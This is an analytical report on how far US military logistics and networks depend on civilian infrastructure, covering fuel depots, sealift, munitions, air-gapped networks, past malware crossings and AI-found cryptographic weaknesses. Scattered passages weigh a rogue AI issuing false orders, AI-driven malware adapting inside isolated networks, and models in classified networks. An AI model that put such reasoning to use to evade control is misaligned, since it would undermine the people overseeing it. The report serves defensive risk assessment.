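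In May 2021, an operating error sent a surge of fuel through the pipes, and some of it collected unnoticed in a drain line for the fire-suppression system. In November, a vehicle hit and broke the line, and fuel reached a well that supplied the Navy's water system. The leak poisoned 6,000 people, as The Garden Island reported in *U.S. military drains fuel from tank facility* (2024).

Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered the depot's closure in March 2022. Crews spent months repairing the old pipes before they could safely drain the tanks. By early March 2024 they had removed 104,703,574 gallons (Corpuz, 2024, *JTF-Red Hill Concludes Removal of Accessible Residual Fuel; Regulatory Inspection in Progress*), nearly all of it by gravity (DVIDS, 2024, *Joint Task Force-Red Hill completes defueling mission*). This was 42 per cent of the official original capacity of 250 million gallons, so a planner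 who used the capacity to estimate the stock would have been too high by more than a factor of two.

Civil Beat reported that about 39 million gallons of the fuel went to Subic Bay in the Philippines, 12 million to California, and 36 million to an industrial park in West Oahu. The rest, roughly 18 million gallons, went to above-ground tanks at Pearl Harbor, so only about half of the fuel stayed in Hawaii.

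Austin argued that spreading fuel around the Pacific was better than keeping so much in one place. Dispersal protects against a missile attack or another leak, since neither would now affect the whole stock. It helps less if shipping breaks down. A base in Hawaii can't use fuel stored in the Philippines unless a tanker can bring it, and Joint Task Force-Red Hill used a civilian-crewed merchant tanker, the Empire State, to move about 11.8 million gallons of the depot's fuel. Moving all of it would have taken about nine loads of that size.

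People outside the Navy had the final say over the Red Hill depot. Navy officials ran it and defended it for years, but state and federal regulators, public pressure and finally an order from the defence secretary closed it. Red Hill also shows that a badly maintained military stockpile can fail while the civilian economy around it works normally.

### NATO's military pipelines

NATO stores its fuel in many depots connected by pipelines. It says the whole system has about 10,000 kilometres of pipeline across 12 countries and can store 4.1 million cubic metres, or about 1.1 billion gallons. The largest part runs through Belgium, France, Germany, Luxembourg and the Netherlands. According to NATO's *Central Europe Pipeline System (CEPS)*, this part has about 5,300 kilometres of pipe connecting 29 NATO depots and six for non-military use, which together can store 1.2 million cubic metres, about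 a quarter more than Red Hill could when full.

A pipeline across fairly flat country needs pumps, because friction uses up the pressure. Engineers estimate the loss with the Darcy–Weisbach equation:

Δp = f × (L/D) × (ρv²/2)

Here L is the length of the pipe, D its diameter, ρ the density of the fuel, v its speed, and f a friction factor that depends on the pipe and the flow. The pipes in the Central European system are 6 to 12 inches wide. Jet fuel moving at one metre per second through a ten-inch pipe, with f at about 0.018, loses roughly 28 bar over 100 kilometres. For gravity to supply that pressure, a depot would have to be about 360 metres above its customer. With its pumps running, such a pipe delivers about 4,400 cubic metres a day. Without them, almost no fuel would flow across level ground.

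The pumping stations therefore need grid electricity or their own power, and NATO's public description gives no figure for how long they could run without the grid. If they stopped, crews could still load trucks and trains at the depots, as long as the loading pumps had power. Delivery would be slower, but probably enough for priority users such as a few air bases.

The system also connects to civilian refineries and seaports, which refill it. In 2016 it delivered about 12 million cubic metres, much of it jet fuel for civilian airports such as Frankfurt and Brussels. At that rate, full depots would last about 36 days without new supplies. The military could make the fuel last longer, because a clause in the commercial contracts gives it priority. Civilian demand would probably also fall if a failure of civilian AI grounded the airlines.

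Commercial customers lower the cost of the system and keep its staff in practice, but they also tie it to civilian scheduling and to companies that might stop working in a crisis. Six countries, including the United States, govern the system through a board. An office in Versailles plans cross-border flows, and four national organisations run the pipes from their own dispatching centres. A general can claim priority, but civilian or national dispatchers have to carry out the request.

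The pipelines also do not reach the countries closest to Russia. Defence Matters, a defence news site, reported in March 2026 that the network ended in western Germany and that eastern allies relied more on roads, railways and local storage. Lieutenant General Kai Rohrschneider, a senior NATO logistics officer, wanted to extend the network into Poland, the Baltic states, Finland and Romania. The extension was then estimated to cost €21 billion and possibly take 25 years, according to Pipeline Technology Journal's *NATO General Urges Extension of Fuel Pipeline Network to Eastern Front*.

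A few weeks after its July 2026 summit in Ankara, NATO approved a $31 billion programme to extend its military fuel pipeline eastward and modernise the existing network, the same journal reported in *NATO Approves $31 Billion Overhaul to Extend Military Fuel Pipeline Eastward*. For many years, though, the eastern countries will still depend on trucks, trains and the fuel in their own storage tanks.

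A software fault can stop the flow of fuel even when the pipes are intact. In *Force Generation under Fire* (2026), Palileo, an Air Force sergeant, warns that intruders in industrial control systems could halt fuel pumps. In May 2021, the company that owns Colonial, America's largest fuel pipeline, shut it down for several days as a precaution after criminals attacked the company's business computers. Stocks at airports and bases covered most of the gap, but a shutdown of a few weeks would have been much harder to cover.

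### Fuel during the war with Iran

The war that began with a joint American and Israeli attack on Iran on 28 February 2026 tested military fuel supplies. Fighting disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, a route for much of the world's oil, and prices rose. By September, oil shipments through the strait had recovered to a six-month high (Rowe, 2026, *Oil shipments through Strait of Hormuz have hit six-month high*).

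The Defense Logistics Agency buys fuel in bulk and resells it to the armed forces. It raised its surcharge by $42 a barrel, or a dollar a gallon, according to a Congressional Budget Office letter that Bureaucracy Times summarised in *The Pentagon's Own Gas Station Is Losing Money on Every Gallon* (2026). The agency collected an extra $835 million from April to June, but GAO estimated that it would still lose $1.82 billion on fuel over the fiscal year.

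These figures give a rough measure of how much fuel the armed forces use. If the surcharge applied to every barrel, $835 million corresponds to sales of about 20 million barrels in three months, or 9 million gallons a day. At that rate, the fuel that crews drained from Red Hill would have lasted the whole department about 11 days, and a full depot would have lasted about 27. The comparison is a little unfair because Red Hill only had to supply the Pacific, but it shows how quickly forces at war can use even a very large stock.

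The reports from that spring were about the cost of fuel. *Higher gas prices fueling pain at the Pentagon* (Beynon, 2026) described a department straining under unplanned expenses, and *US lawmakers weigh aviation fuel cost increase from Iran war* (Stassis, 2026) covered a hearing where members of Congress discussed the cost of aviation fuel. The Pentagon could pay more because refineries, tankers and banks were still working. If an AI failure disabled the refineries or the payment system, a larger budget would not produce fuel. So although the war is good evidence that American forces can cope with expensive fuel, it is weak evidence that they could manage if civilian supply stopped.

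### Government-owned ships and civilian crews

More than 85 per cent of American combat power is in the continental United States, according to *Statement of General Randall Reed* (Reed, 2026), testimony to the Senate by the head of US Transportation Command. Aircraft can carry soldiers and urgent cargo overseas, but tanks and most heavy supplies have to go by sea. The government owns a fleet of cargo ships for this purpose, which mostly sit at piers with small maintenance crews until a crisis. The largest part is the Ready Reserve Force, which belongs to the Maritime Administration, a civilian agency in the Department of Transportation.

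In September 2019 Transportation Command tested the fleet in an unannounced exercise called Turbo Activation, calling up 33 of the 61 ships. Most had five days to start their engines, take on full crews and leave for sea trials. General Stephen Lyons, who then led the command, first estimated that 80 to 85 per cent had activated as ordered, which would be about 27 ships.

The final report was less favourable. Only about 64 per cent of the fleet had been ready for orders before the test, because some ships were under repair, and about 64 per cent of the ships called up then met the full standard. Multiplying the two gives about 41 per cent for the whole fleet, compared with the 85 per cent the command wanted.

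One reason was the age of the ships that took part, which averaged 43 years, compared with about 15 for commercial ships. Many had steam engines, which have almost disappeared from commercial shipping, so few engineers still know how to run them. The organisers had difficulty finding enough steam engineers for this test, though they managed it, and they expected the search to get harder, according to Defense News' *The US military ran the largest stress test of its sealift fleet* (2019).

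The crews are civilian merchant mariners, and the government cannot order them aboard as it can Navy sailors. In 2018 the Maritime Administration estimated that 11,768 qualified mariners were available and that running the reserve and commercial fleets together would take 11,678. This left a margin of 90, less than one per cent, assuming everyone volunteered.

A long war would need more mariners, because crews have to go home, and without replacements the ships might have to stop even with plenty of fuel. RAND's *Approaches to Strategic Sealift Readiness* concluded that there might be enough mariners for the first activation but that they could wait a long time for relief. An official working group had estimated in 2017 that sustained operations would leave the country about 1,800 mariners short. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, still reported a 15 per cent shortfall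 in April.

RAND also criticised the tests because crews in a Turbo Activation do not have to do everything a real mission would require, and some ships have taken part several times while others have rarely or never done so. gCaptain's *Turbo Activation Ready Set Sealift* noted that the organisers of a later exercise had left at least one ship of each class at the pier, where it could supply parts and possibly crew to its sister ships. If every ship had to sail at once, that reserve would disappear. The tests therefore probably overstate how well the fleet would perform in a full mobilisation.

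RAND also argued that the ships do not need to be as ready as the rules require, because railways, ports and army units could not deliver cargo to them fast enough. If so, some of the money for rapid activation would be better spent elsewhere. The failure of a civilian railway could also leave a fully ready ship without cargo.

The fleet is still old. Lopez (2025) reported that in March 2025 the median age of its 46 roll-on/roll-off ships, which let vehicles drive on and off, was 47 years. A year later, Reed told the Senate that the government had bought seven used ships, of which three were in service and four were due during 2026. Fourteen old ships retired in 2025 and 2026, including all eight of the fleet's fast ships. Ships that had carried the Army's forward stocks replaced much of the lost cargo space, but another 11 ships are due to retire between 2027 and 2031.

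The government's ships are meant for the first wave of a deployment. According to Reed, a programme that lets the military call on commercial ships in wartime would provide nearly 20 per cent of the capacity for moving dry cargo with a deploying force, but over 95 per cent of that for supplying the force by sea afterwards. The government could therefore transport much of an army overseas in its own ships and then be unable to keep it supplied without shipping companies.

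Air transport has a similar split. Reed reported that the military could add 253 commercial aircraft to its own in an emergency. It owns its refuelling aircraft, but these depend on airfields. During the Iran war, US forces made up to 5,000 flights from European bases, and 12 KC-135 refuelling aircraft were damaged, according to an inspector general's report described in The Jerusalem Post's *US-Iran war has caused supply-chain bottlenecks in Pentagon, report finds*. Iran also attacked the Navy's logistics hub in Bahrain.

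Some of the refuelling aircraft operated from Istres in southern France, The Maritime Executive reported in *US Forces Settle into New Battle Rhythm as Reinforcements Arrive*. NATO had increased fuel deliveries to the same base through its pipelines for the Libyan campaign in 2011. A second set of bases on a working fuel network was an advantage, but it depended on other countries' governments and infrastructure. In July 2026 Iran was attacking power and desalination plants in Kuwait, which shows how a host country's utilities can fail while American equipment on a nearby base remains intact.

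In August the Maritime Administration called up the training ship Empire State, which shares its name with the tanker from Red Hill, for about 170 days. The government did not announce the ship's mission. The ship has a hospital and can house up to 1,000 people. The Maritime Executive's *MARAD Calls Up Training Ship Empire State for Federal Service* reported a rumour that it would go to the military base on Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean. The ship belonged to a programme designed for such missions, so the call-up does not prove desperation. But about 400 new students had just arrived at the New York college that trains on it, and taking their ship could slow the supply of mariners that the rest of the fleet needs.

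The fleet depends on volunteer crews, so thousands of people have to agree before it can sail. This makes it hard for a rogue AI system to use the ships by issuing false orders. It also makes it hard for a legitimate government to use them if mariners cannot be reached or would rather stay with their families in a blackout. Such a failure would strand forces, but their commanders would still be in charge of them.

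### Ammunition plants and depots

The US Army owns most of the plants that make conventional shells, bombs and the explosives inside them. Private companies run many of these plants with their own workers. BAE Systems operates the Holston Army Ammunition Plant in Tennessee, which dates from 1942 and is the main American source of the powerful military explosives RDX and HMX. No other American plant could quickly replace its output.

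Holston needs industrial chemicals, electricity, river water and a lot of steam. The plant recovers and reuses some of its chemicals, but it still buys raw materials from commercial suppliers. Its boilers now burn natural gas instead of coal. Gas is cleaner, but the switch may have shortened the time the plant could run if fuel deliveries stopped, because a plant can store months of coal in a yard, whereas gas has to keep arriving by pipeline.

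Holston also handles only one step in making a shell. Another Army plant, in Scranton, Pennsylvania, forges the steel bodies, a plant in Iowa fills them with explosive, and one in Radford, Virginia, makes the propellant that fires them. Private companies make many of the fuzes. The scarcest component limits output. For example, if suppliers delivered 50,000 bodies, 40,000 propellant charges and 30,000 fuzes in a month, the Army would get only 30,000 complete shells.

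A publicly owned explosives plant can still depend on a foreign factory or a civilian chemical company for components. The United States stopped making TNT in the 1980s and came to rely on imports. In November 2024 the Army ordered a new TNT plant in Kentucky, which will take several years to build.

The depots are better prepared for a short crisis because they store finished weapons. Government employees run some of them, including the McAlester Army Ammunition Plant in Oklahoma, which stores ammunition and fills bombs. Other depots repair tanks, helicopters and electronics. They need utilities and commercial parts to continue repairs for long, but trucks can carry away stored shells without either.

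The weapons that the United States used fastest in 2026 came from private factories. Bureaucracy Times reported a Budget Office estimate that the Iran war and the shorter war of 2025 together used between half and two-thirds of the American stock of four kinds of missile interceptor. New interceptors typically arrive three to five years after they are ordered and cost between about $4 million and $28 million each.

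The inspector general also found a munitions shortfall and supply bottlenecks. Defense Secretary Hegseth denied reports of shortages, according to the Jerusalem Post, and President Trump had described ammunition as "virtually unlimited". The inspector general's finding is more credible because it came from inside the department and contradicted its political leaders. It also fits the Budget Office's estimate. American factories could not keep up even though they had working power, networks and suppliers throughout.

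Ammunition has to move through special ports as well as be made in factories. The Army's two main ammunition ports are at Sunny Point in North Carolina and Concord in California. Reed reported a contract for a 6.25-megawatt backup power plant at Concord. If the plant burns diesel and runs continuously at full output, it will use around 10,000 gallons a day, so meeting the 90-day target that Hegseth has set for major bases would take about 900,000 gallons. It would need much less at a lower load.

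If civilian AI failed, ammunition production would probably be less urgent than fuel or communications. Troops guarding a power station or delivering food would use very little ammunition, and existing stocks of rifle rounds and shells would last much longer than most bases' diesel. Production would matter more if the breakdown lasted for years or a foreign enemy attacked during it.

### Nuclear-powered ships

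Propulsion fuel hardly limits how long nuclear-powered submarines and aircraft carriers can operate. A reactor in one of the newer American attack submarines can run for the submarine's whole service life of more than 30 years, and an aircraft carrier needs new reactor fuel about once in 50 years. These fuel stocks last thousands of days, so something else always runs out first.

Food usually limits how long a nuclear-powered submarine can operate without resupply. The reactor supplies electricity to make fresh water and oxygen from seawater, but the crew can store only about 90 days of food. Smaller rations could extend this, while a serious breakdown or illness could end a patrol early. About three months without a delivery is longer than most military systems can manage, and the submarine needs no civilian network during that time.

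A carrier has the same advantage in propulsion but needs far more supplies. It carries about 3 million gallons of jet fuel. For illustration, if its aircraft flew 100 missions a day and used 2,000 gallons on each, the fuel would last 15 days. The captain could save fuel by flying less, but a carrier that cannot fly its aircraft has lost most of its purpose. Its escort destroyers also burn oil.

Supply ships deliver this fuel at sea. Two of them transferred nearly 8 million gallons during a multinational exercise in the Pacific in the summer of 2026, according to Seapower Magazine's *MSC Ships Complete Logistics Support During RIMPAC 2026* (2026). Over about seven weeks, that averaged roughly 160,000 gallons a day, less than the single carrier in the example would use to fly its aircraft. Civilian mariners working for the Navy crew these ships. In 2024 the Navy planned to take 17 support ships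 out of service because it could not find enough people to run them.

The Iran war showed how long a carrier can stay at sea when supplies keep coming. By July 2026, the USS Abraham Lincoln was on a record-breaking deployment, according to The Maritime Executive. Long deployments wear out equipment unrelated to the reactor. Palileo cites the USS Gerald R. Ford, one of the world's most advanced warships, whose sewage system repeatedly clogged and failed.

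Missile submarines don't have to fuel aircraft or move cargo. If civilian infrastructure failed while one was on patrol, its crew could keep waiting for orders until the food ran low, and people ashore would have weeks to restore communications or settle who was in command. Starting the next patrol would be harder, because the submarine would have to return to a base with food, spare parts and working repair shops, and the technicians who prepare it for sea would need a way to get to work.

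## Military networks kept apart from the internet

Ships, depots and bases get most of their instructions over computer networks. The armed forces keep the most sensitive networks apart from the internet so that a fault or an intruder in civilian systems cannot easily reach them. But some military networks described as separate still share cables, software or mathematics with the public internet.

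### Four grades of separation

The strictest form of separation is an air gap, where data can move between networks only if people carry it on discs or drives or type it in by hand.

A data diode, the usual device for a one-way link, has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and only a light sensor at the other, so data can't travel back. If the diode points outwards, a control system can report its condition without accepting outside commands. If it points inwards, a classified network can collect weather data without leaking secrets, but a malicious file can still get in. The sender gets no confirmation that a file has arrived, so it often has to send the file several times, as the crew of an E-6B does when broadcasting to a submarine.

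A filtered link carries data both ways through a checkpoint called a guard. Software in the guard blocks any message that does not match a permitted format, and sometimes a person reviews messages too. A ship's position is easy to check because it is a few numbers in a fixed order, but a slide presentation is much harder because it can contain hidden text and small programs.

A network that uses encrypted separation shares cables with other users. A device at each site encrypts data before it leaves the building, and a matching device at the other end decrypts it. This is far cheaper than laying private cables around the world. Encryption keeps the telephone company from reading the data, but the link still fails if the company's equipment loses power.

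| Arrangement | What an outsider needs to get in | Effect if the public network fails |
|---|---|---|
| Air gap | A person or an infected drive | None directly |
| One-way link | A malicious file, if the link points inwards | That supply of data stops |
| Filtered link | A file that gets past the filter | Outside data and messages stop |
| Encrypted separation | A broken encryption method, a stolen key or an infected site | Sites may lose contact with each other |

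### Where American networks fit

SIPRNet, the Secret Internet Protocol Router Network, is the Pentagon's main network for information classified up to secret. Hundreds of thousands of people can use it. JWICS, the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System, carries top-secret intelligence. Both use the same basic technology as the internet but run on separate equipment.

Between sites, these networks rely largely on encryption to keep their traffic separate, although news reports often call them air-gapped. The traffic crosses shared or leased lines, encrypted by devices approved by the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency that breaks codes and protects government communications. Filtered and one-way links connect the networks to less secret ones.

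Nuclear command uses a mixture of physical separation and encryption. The buried cables between missile silos and launch centres are probably the closest to an air gap. Commercial satellite links have to rely on encryption. Until 2019, one of the Air Force's nuclear messaging systems stored data on eight-inch floppy disks from the 1970s, which few attackers could have reached remotely. The detailed design of the network is secret, so outsiders cannot tell how each link is separated.

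Much of military transport runs on unclassified networks with gateways to the internet. *Vulnerabilities in Weapons Systems* (Schneier and Wheeler, 2021) describes a 2017 conference at which Schneier learned that US Transportation Command's logistics computers were mostly unclassified and on the internet. Its commanders had told Congress a few years earlier that about 90 per cent of its transactions went over unclassified systems. This evidence is old, but the reason for using unclassified systems remains, because the command hires railways, airlines and shipping companies, whose booking clerks do not have access to SIPRNet.

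A Senate investigation published in 2014 found about 20 successful Chinese intrusions into the command's contractors in one year, only two of which the command had known about.

Planners keep the schedule for a deployment on SIPRNet, but the people who carry it out book trains and track containers on unclassified systems. If a failure of civilian AI corrupted those systems, a brigade could still receive a secret order to move, but its officers might not be able to find out which ship was carrying their ammunition.

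### How malware has crossed the gap

In 2008 someone plugged an infected flash drive into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. Two years later William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, disclosed that a malicious program on the drive had spread through classified and unclassified systems of Central Command, which directs American forces in the region. The Washington Post reported that the program, which researchers called agent.btz, had reached the classified networks SIPRNet and JWICS, and that investigators suspected someone in Afghanistan had used a drive in an internet cafe and then in a classified computer.

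NSA analysts noticed agent.btz in October 2008 because it was trying to send signals out from inside a classified network. The network's isolation had not kept it out, but made it harder for the program to send information back. It is still unclear whether it sent any secrets out. Lynn blamed a foreign intelligence agency, but some officers who worked on the clean-up told Wired they doubted this because agent.btz resembled a fairly ordinary worm.

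The clean-up took about 14 months, seemingly more because of the state of the networks than because of the program's sophistication. General Kevin Chilton, who led US Strategic Command, said he had asked how many computers were on the network and could not get an answer in over a month.

The Pentagon banned flash drives in November 2008 and allowed approved ones back for limited uses in 2010. It also installed more monitoring software and, in 2010, opened US Cyber Command, which brought the defence of military networks under one headquarters. The ban did not cover compact discs. Early in 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied hundreds of thousands of SIPRNet documents onto discs and later gave the documents to WikiLeaks. The Pentagon then restricted disc-writing as well.

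Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in 2010, showed that malware could cross an air gap and damage physical equipment. It attacked the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran and probably destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. It spread through removable drives and engineering files, and the first organisations it infected included contractors to Iranian industry. Journalists have traced it to the United States and Israel, but neither government has acknowledged responsibility.

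Two features of Stuxnet matter for military control. It replayed normal readings to the plant's operators while it damaged the machines, so the operators could still give commands but did not know they needed to. Part of it also carried valid digital signatures, which let a computer check who issued a program and whether anyone has altered it. The attackers made these signatures with keys stolen from two Taiwanese companies, so Windows treated that part as legitimate software.

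In 2021 the security company ESET reviewed 17 sets of malicious tools for attacking air-gapped networks, which researchers had exposed over about 15 years. All of them used USB drives to carry data across the gap. None relied on methods that academics have demonstrated in laboratories, such as picking up radio waves or sounds from a computer. Some attackers worked remotely, by infecting an internet-connected computer and waiting for an employee to carry a drive from it to the isolated network. Others seem to have had a helper on site.

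ESET's survey covered only malware that had been discovered and publicly reported, so it would miss, for example, a chip altered at the factory. It is still good evidence about where to start defending, because USB drives worked as a way in for 15 years against organisations with strong reasons to block them. ESET's advice included closing unneeded USB ports and cleaning drives before use.

Software updates are harder to block, since an isolated network needs them too. In 2020 investigators discovered that Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in a genuine update from SolarWinds, which makes network-management software. Up to 18,000 customers installed the update, and the code then contacted the hackers over the internet for instructions. On an isolated network the update would have installed the same code, but the hackers probably could not have controlled it.

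### What newer AI systems change

To attack an isolated network, an intruder needs a flaw in its software and a way to deliver code that exploits the flaw. AI systems have made flaws much easier to find but have helped less with delivering the code.

An attacker can look for flaws in a network without having access to it. Schneier and Wheeler pointed out that many military systems contain the same foreign chips and code as commercial ones. An attacker can therefore get a copy of a commercial program and have an AI system study it for months without the military noticing.

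In August 2025, in the final of a contest run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, AI systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software, along with 18 real ones. Models have improved a great deal since then. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies wrote that the weaknesses "have always existed", so human experts had evidently missed them, or at least had not published them, even though finding such weaknesses earns people reputations in the field.

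The US government expects such abilities to spread. In a joint statement on 2 December, the Office of the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA (the civilian cybersecurity agency) referred to their "inevitable widespread use", including by criminals and foreign adversaries.

All this is indirect evidence about isolated networks. No public test seems to have measured how often an AI system could get into one. A simple calculation shows how better flaw-finding could matter anyway. Suppose each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of getting code across the gap, and a 20 per cent chance that the code then works. The chance of success per attempt is p = 0.05 × 0.20, or 1 per cent. Over n independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

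P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success (p), the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds (P) is about 18 per cent. If AI raised the chance of having a working flaw from 20 to 80 per cent, p would rise to 4 per cent and P to about 56 per cent. If the network's owners then halved the chance of delivery by controlling drives more strictly, P would fall to about 33 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show why guards, cleaners and USB ports matter more as software flaws become easier to find.

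An AI system might also be partly able to work without outside instructions. Ordinary malware on an isolated network can do only what its developers prepared, whereas malware containing a capable AI model could adapt to what it found there. Such a model would need a lot of computing power, which would make it harder to smuggle in and easier to notice. AI models running inside classified networks would already have that computing power and permission to use it.

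### The cryptographic weaknesses disclosed in December 2026

When networks are separated by encryption, their security depends on the mathematics behind it. Most systems encrypt the bulk of their data with a secret key that both ends share. They often use public-key cryptography to agree on that key over an open line and to sign messages and software. Public-key methods depend on problems that are easy to set but extremely hard to solve, such as finding the factors of a very large number.

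Anthropic and OpenAI have not named the weakened methods or published how the attacks work. They reported the weaknesses to the US government and restricted access to the findings. They say there is no immediate threat to the public. The joint government statement makes the slightly narrower claim that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms now in use.

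On 2 December the NSA (2026) told the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems, which include classified and military networks, to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. These newer public-key methods use different mathematics and are meant to resist quantum computers as well as ordinary ones. According to Anthropic and OpenAI, the newer methods do not share the weaknesses.

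Cryptographers have tried to work out from the NSA's advice which encryption methods may be weak. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) concluded that elliptic curves with 256-bit keys are probably broken or much weaker than people had believed. Elliptic curves are a family of public-key methods, and the 256-bit ones protect much of the web. The NSA's list of methods to look for includes these curves but leaves out RSA, an older method based on factoring. The NSA also allows RSA or a 384-bit curve as a temporary measure. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin drew similar conclusions in *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026), and inferred that AI had probably made no progress on factoring.

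Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance had already specified the 384-bit curve and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits. The same choices would therefore have appeared with or without a new attack. This is a strong objection. Valsorda's reading is still plausible, but it is an inference that the public wording can neither confirm nor rule out.

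The NSA's temporary measures make sense if the attack is a shortcut rather than a complete break. The best publicly known general attack on an elliptic curve with n-bit keys takes about 2^(n/2) steps, or 2¹²⁸ for a 256-bit curve and 2¹⁹² for a 384-bit one. The actual size of the reduction is secret, but if a new method cut both exponents by a third, breaking the smaller curve would take about 2⁸⁵ steps, which a rich government could perhaps manage. Breaking the larger curve would still take 2¹²⁸ steps, the number previously thought necessary for the smaller one.

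Classified networks are less exposed than they first appear. The methods that the NSA wants operators to find and remove never had approval for national security systems, according to Matishak and Martin (2026) in *Feds*, an article in The Record. A SIPRNet link that follows the rules should therefore not depend on them. The NSA has also long supplied many military encryption devices with shared secret keys, which people load by hand, and a weakness in public-key mathematics would not expose those keys. The number of links that work this way is not public.

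Some links may not follow the rules. The NSA first tells operators to inventory the cryptography they use, which implies that many don't have an inventory. In 2008, Chilton similarly didn't know how many computers he had.

The unclassified transport systems are probably more vulnerable, because they must connect to companies that use ordinary internet security. If Valsorda is right, an attacker with the resources to use the new method could read or forge a shipping company's traffic before SIPRNet's. This is one of the clearer examples of civilian systems failing earlier than military ones. Such an attack would disrupt supply but would not by itself give the attacker control of forces.

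The military cannot protect messages that somebody has already copied. The NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted traffic now, hoping to decrypt it later. Bellovin noted that the agency has secrets it wants to keep for 75 years or more. An old war plan could help an enemy predict what commanders would do, but reading it would not let anyone issue a new order.

Forged signatures would be more dangerous for control. Hurst explained that an attacker who could forge them could impersonate a server or sign a software update. This would affect air-gapped networks too, because their technicians check the signature on an update before carrying it in. The makers of Stuxnet signed their code with stolen keys, which they would not have needed if they had had a practical way to forge signatures.

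The NSA warns that firmware, the basic software built into a device, may check signatures using methods that are difficult or impossible to update after purchase. Hurst suggested that buyers ask suppliers how to change the method, since doing so might require replacing the circuit board. A military radio may stay in service for decades, so a bad purchase in 2026 could still be a problem in the 2040s.

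From 1 January 2027, new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant cryptography, as Otto (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. Reports differ on the deadline for the rest of the federal government. Otto writes that an executive order in June 2026 moved it from 2035 to 2030. Matishak and Martin report that agencies have until 2035 to finish the switch, but must protect their most important systems by 2030 and switch those systems' digital signatures by 2031. Both reports may describe parts of the same order.

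Federal agencies' record on past deadlines is a reason for doubt. Hurst recalled that the White House told agencies to add signatures to their internet address records by December 2009. Nearly 17 years later, a government scan still finds federal sites without these signatures.

The NSA seems to value speed over neatness. Valsorda pointed out that it now accepts a hybrid method, in which two computers combine an old and a new way of agreeing on a key, so an attacker has to break both. The agency had previously discouraged hybrids, but this one is already widely available.

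In the same week, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on structured lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. Bellovin wrote that the attack would require a quantum computer larger than the universe. NIST (2026), the federal agency that issues the standards, assessed the result and remained confident in them. According to Otto, Anthropic said it was somewhat less confident in the mathematics over the long run. The result is unrelated to the weaknesses in current cryptography and is no reason to delay adopting the new standards.

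If every classified network moves to the same lattice-based cryptographic standards, a future discovery could weaken all of them at once, along with the civilian internet. As a precaution, the NSA recommends buying equipment with enough memory and processing power to change methods again.

### What isolation costs

Isolated networks get software fixes late. Someone has to download each fix, check it, carry it across and install it, often one site at a time. If suppliers fix λ serious flaws a year and each fix takes an average of T years to arrive, the average number of known but unrepaired flaws is:

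N = λ × T

A network that needs 50 fixes a year has about two known flaws open at any time if it takes two weeks to install each fix, and about 12 if it takes 90 days. If AI doubled the rate at which people found flaws, those numbers would rise to about four and 25. An air gap makes each flaw harder to exploit, but a network that has relied on the gap for years can be very vulnerable to anything that gets across it.

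False confidence adds to the problem. Schneier and Wheeler cite a 2018 GAO report that testers routinely found serious flaws in weapons under development, while the officials in charge believed the systems were secure and dismissed some test results as unrealistic. When GAO followed up three years later, three of the five programmes it examined had no cybersecurity requirements in their contracts.

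Manual transfers take time and can introduce malware. A unit that bans removable drives avoids infection by that route but may have to retype data, which leads to mistakes. Most organisations compromise by having a few trained people scan and carry files. Those people become valuable targets, and transfers can stop if they are absent in a crisis.

Data on an isolated network also goes out of date. If staff copy ship positions to it once a day, a cargo ship travelling at 15 knots may be 360 nautical miles from its recorded position by the next update. A day's delay rarely matters for a stored war plan, but a few minutes may be too long for an aircraft looking for a moving target.

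*Friction, Fog, and Failure in a Software-Defined Force* (Quitugua, 2025) describes what happens when forces design their equipment for a constant connection and then lose it. Targeting data goes stale, and users may be unable to log in because the system that checks their identity is somewhere else. Quitugua, a former Marine pilot, wants each unit to have its own computing power and a local copy of the data it needs. Some of this is opinion, and he acknowledges that his current work in commercial cybersecurity gives him an interest in the subject. But a base can easily check the point about logging in by disconnecting its outside links for a day and seeing who is locked out.

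Local copies would help most on networks kept apart from the internet by encryption. In a long blackout, SIPRNet could stop working between bases even with its encryption intact, because the commercial lines that carry it could fail. Staff inside a headquarters with its own generators and servers could still read their files and message each other, but they would need radios or satellites to reach anyone else.

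Isolation helps most against a hostile AI system that spreads over the internet. Such a system cannot reach an air-gapped computer directly, and any code it gets onto one has to work largely without outside help. RAND's studies of a government facing a rogue AI examine how much this would help. In an ordinary outage, an air gap matters less than fuel and spare parts.

Cyber Command can order military units to disconnect a compromised system. The decision is easy for a weapons-control network that already works on its own. Disconnecting the transport network would keep an intruder from spreading further, but it would also cut off the railways and shipping companies that move the Army. Officers would have to choose quickly between working with records that might be false and working with none. Schneier and Wheeler recommended war games in which essential systems fail or give users false information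 at random, so that officers can practice making that choice.

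## AI models running inside classified networks

An air gap does not keep out software that a network's owner installs on purpose. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024, and they now use several competing models too. The suppliers sell closely related models to businesses and the public, so the same cause could disable civilian and military systems together.

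### Which models the Pentagon uses

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI (Albon, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, 2025). Anthropic's contract was worth up to $200 million over two years.

For unclassified work, staff use GenAI.mil, a portal that opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. xAI's Grok and a military version of ChatGPT were added on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Staff may use the military ChatGPT for "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not secret (Oliverio, 2026, *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform*). Typical tasks include planning, logistics and administration.

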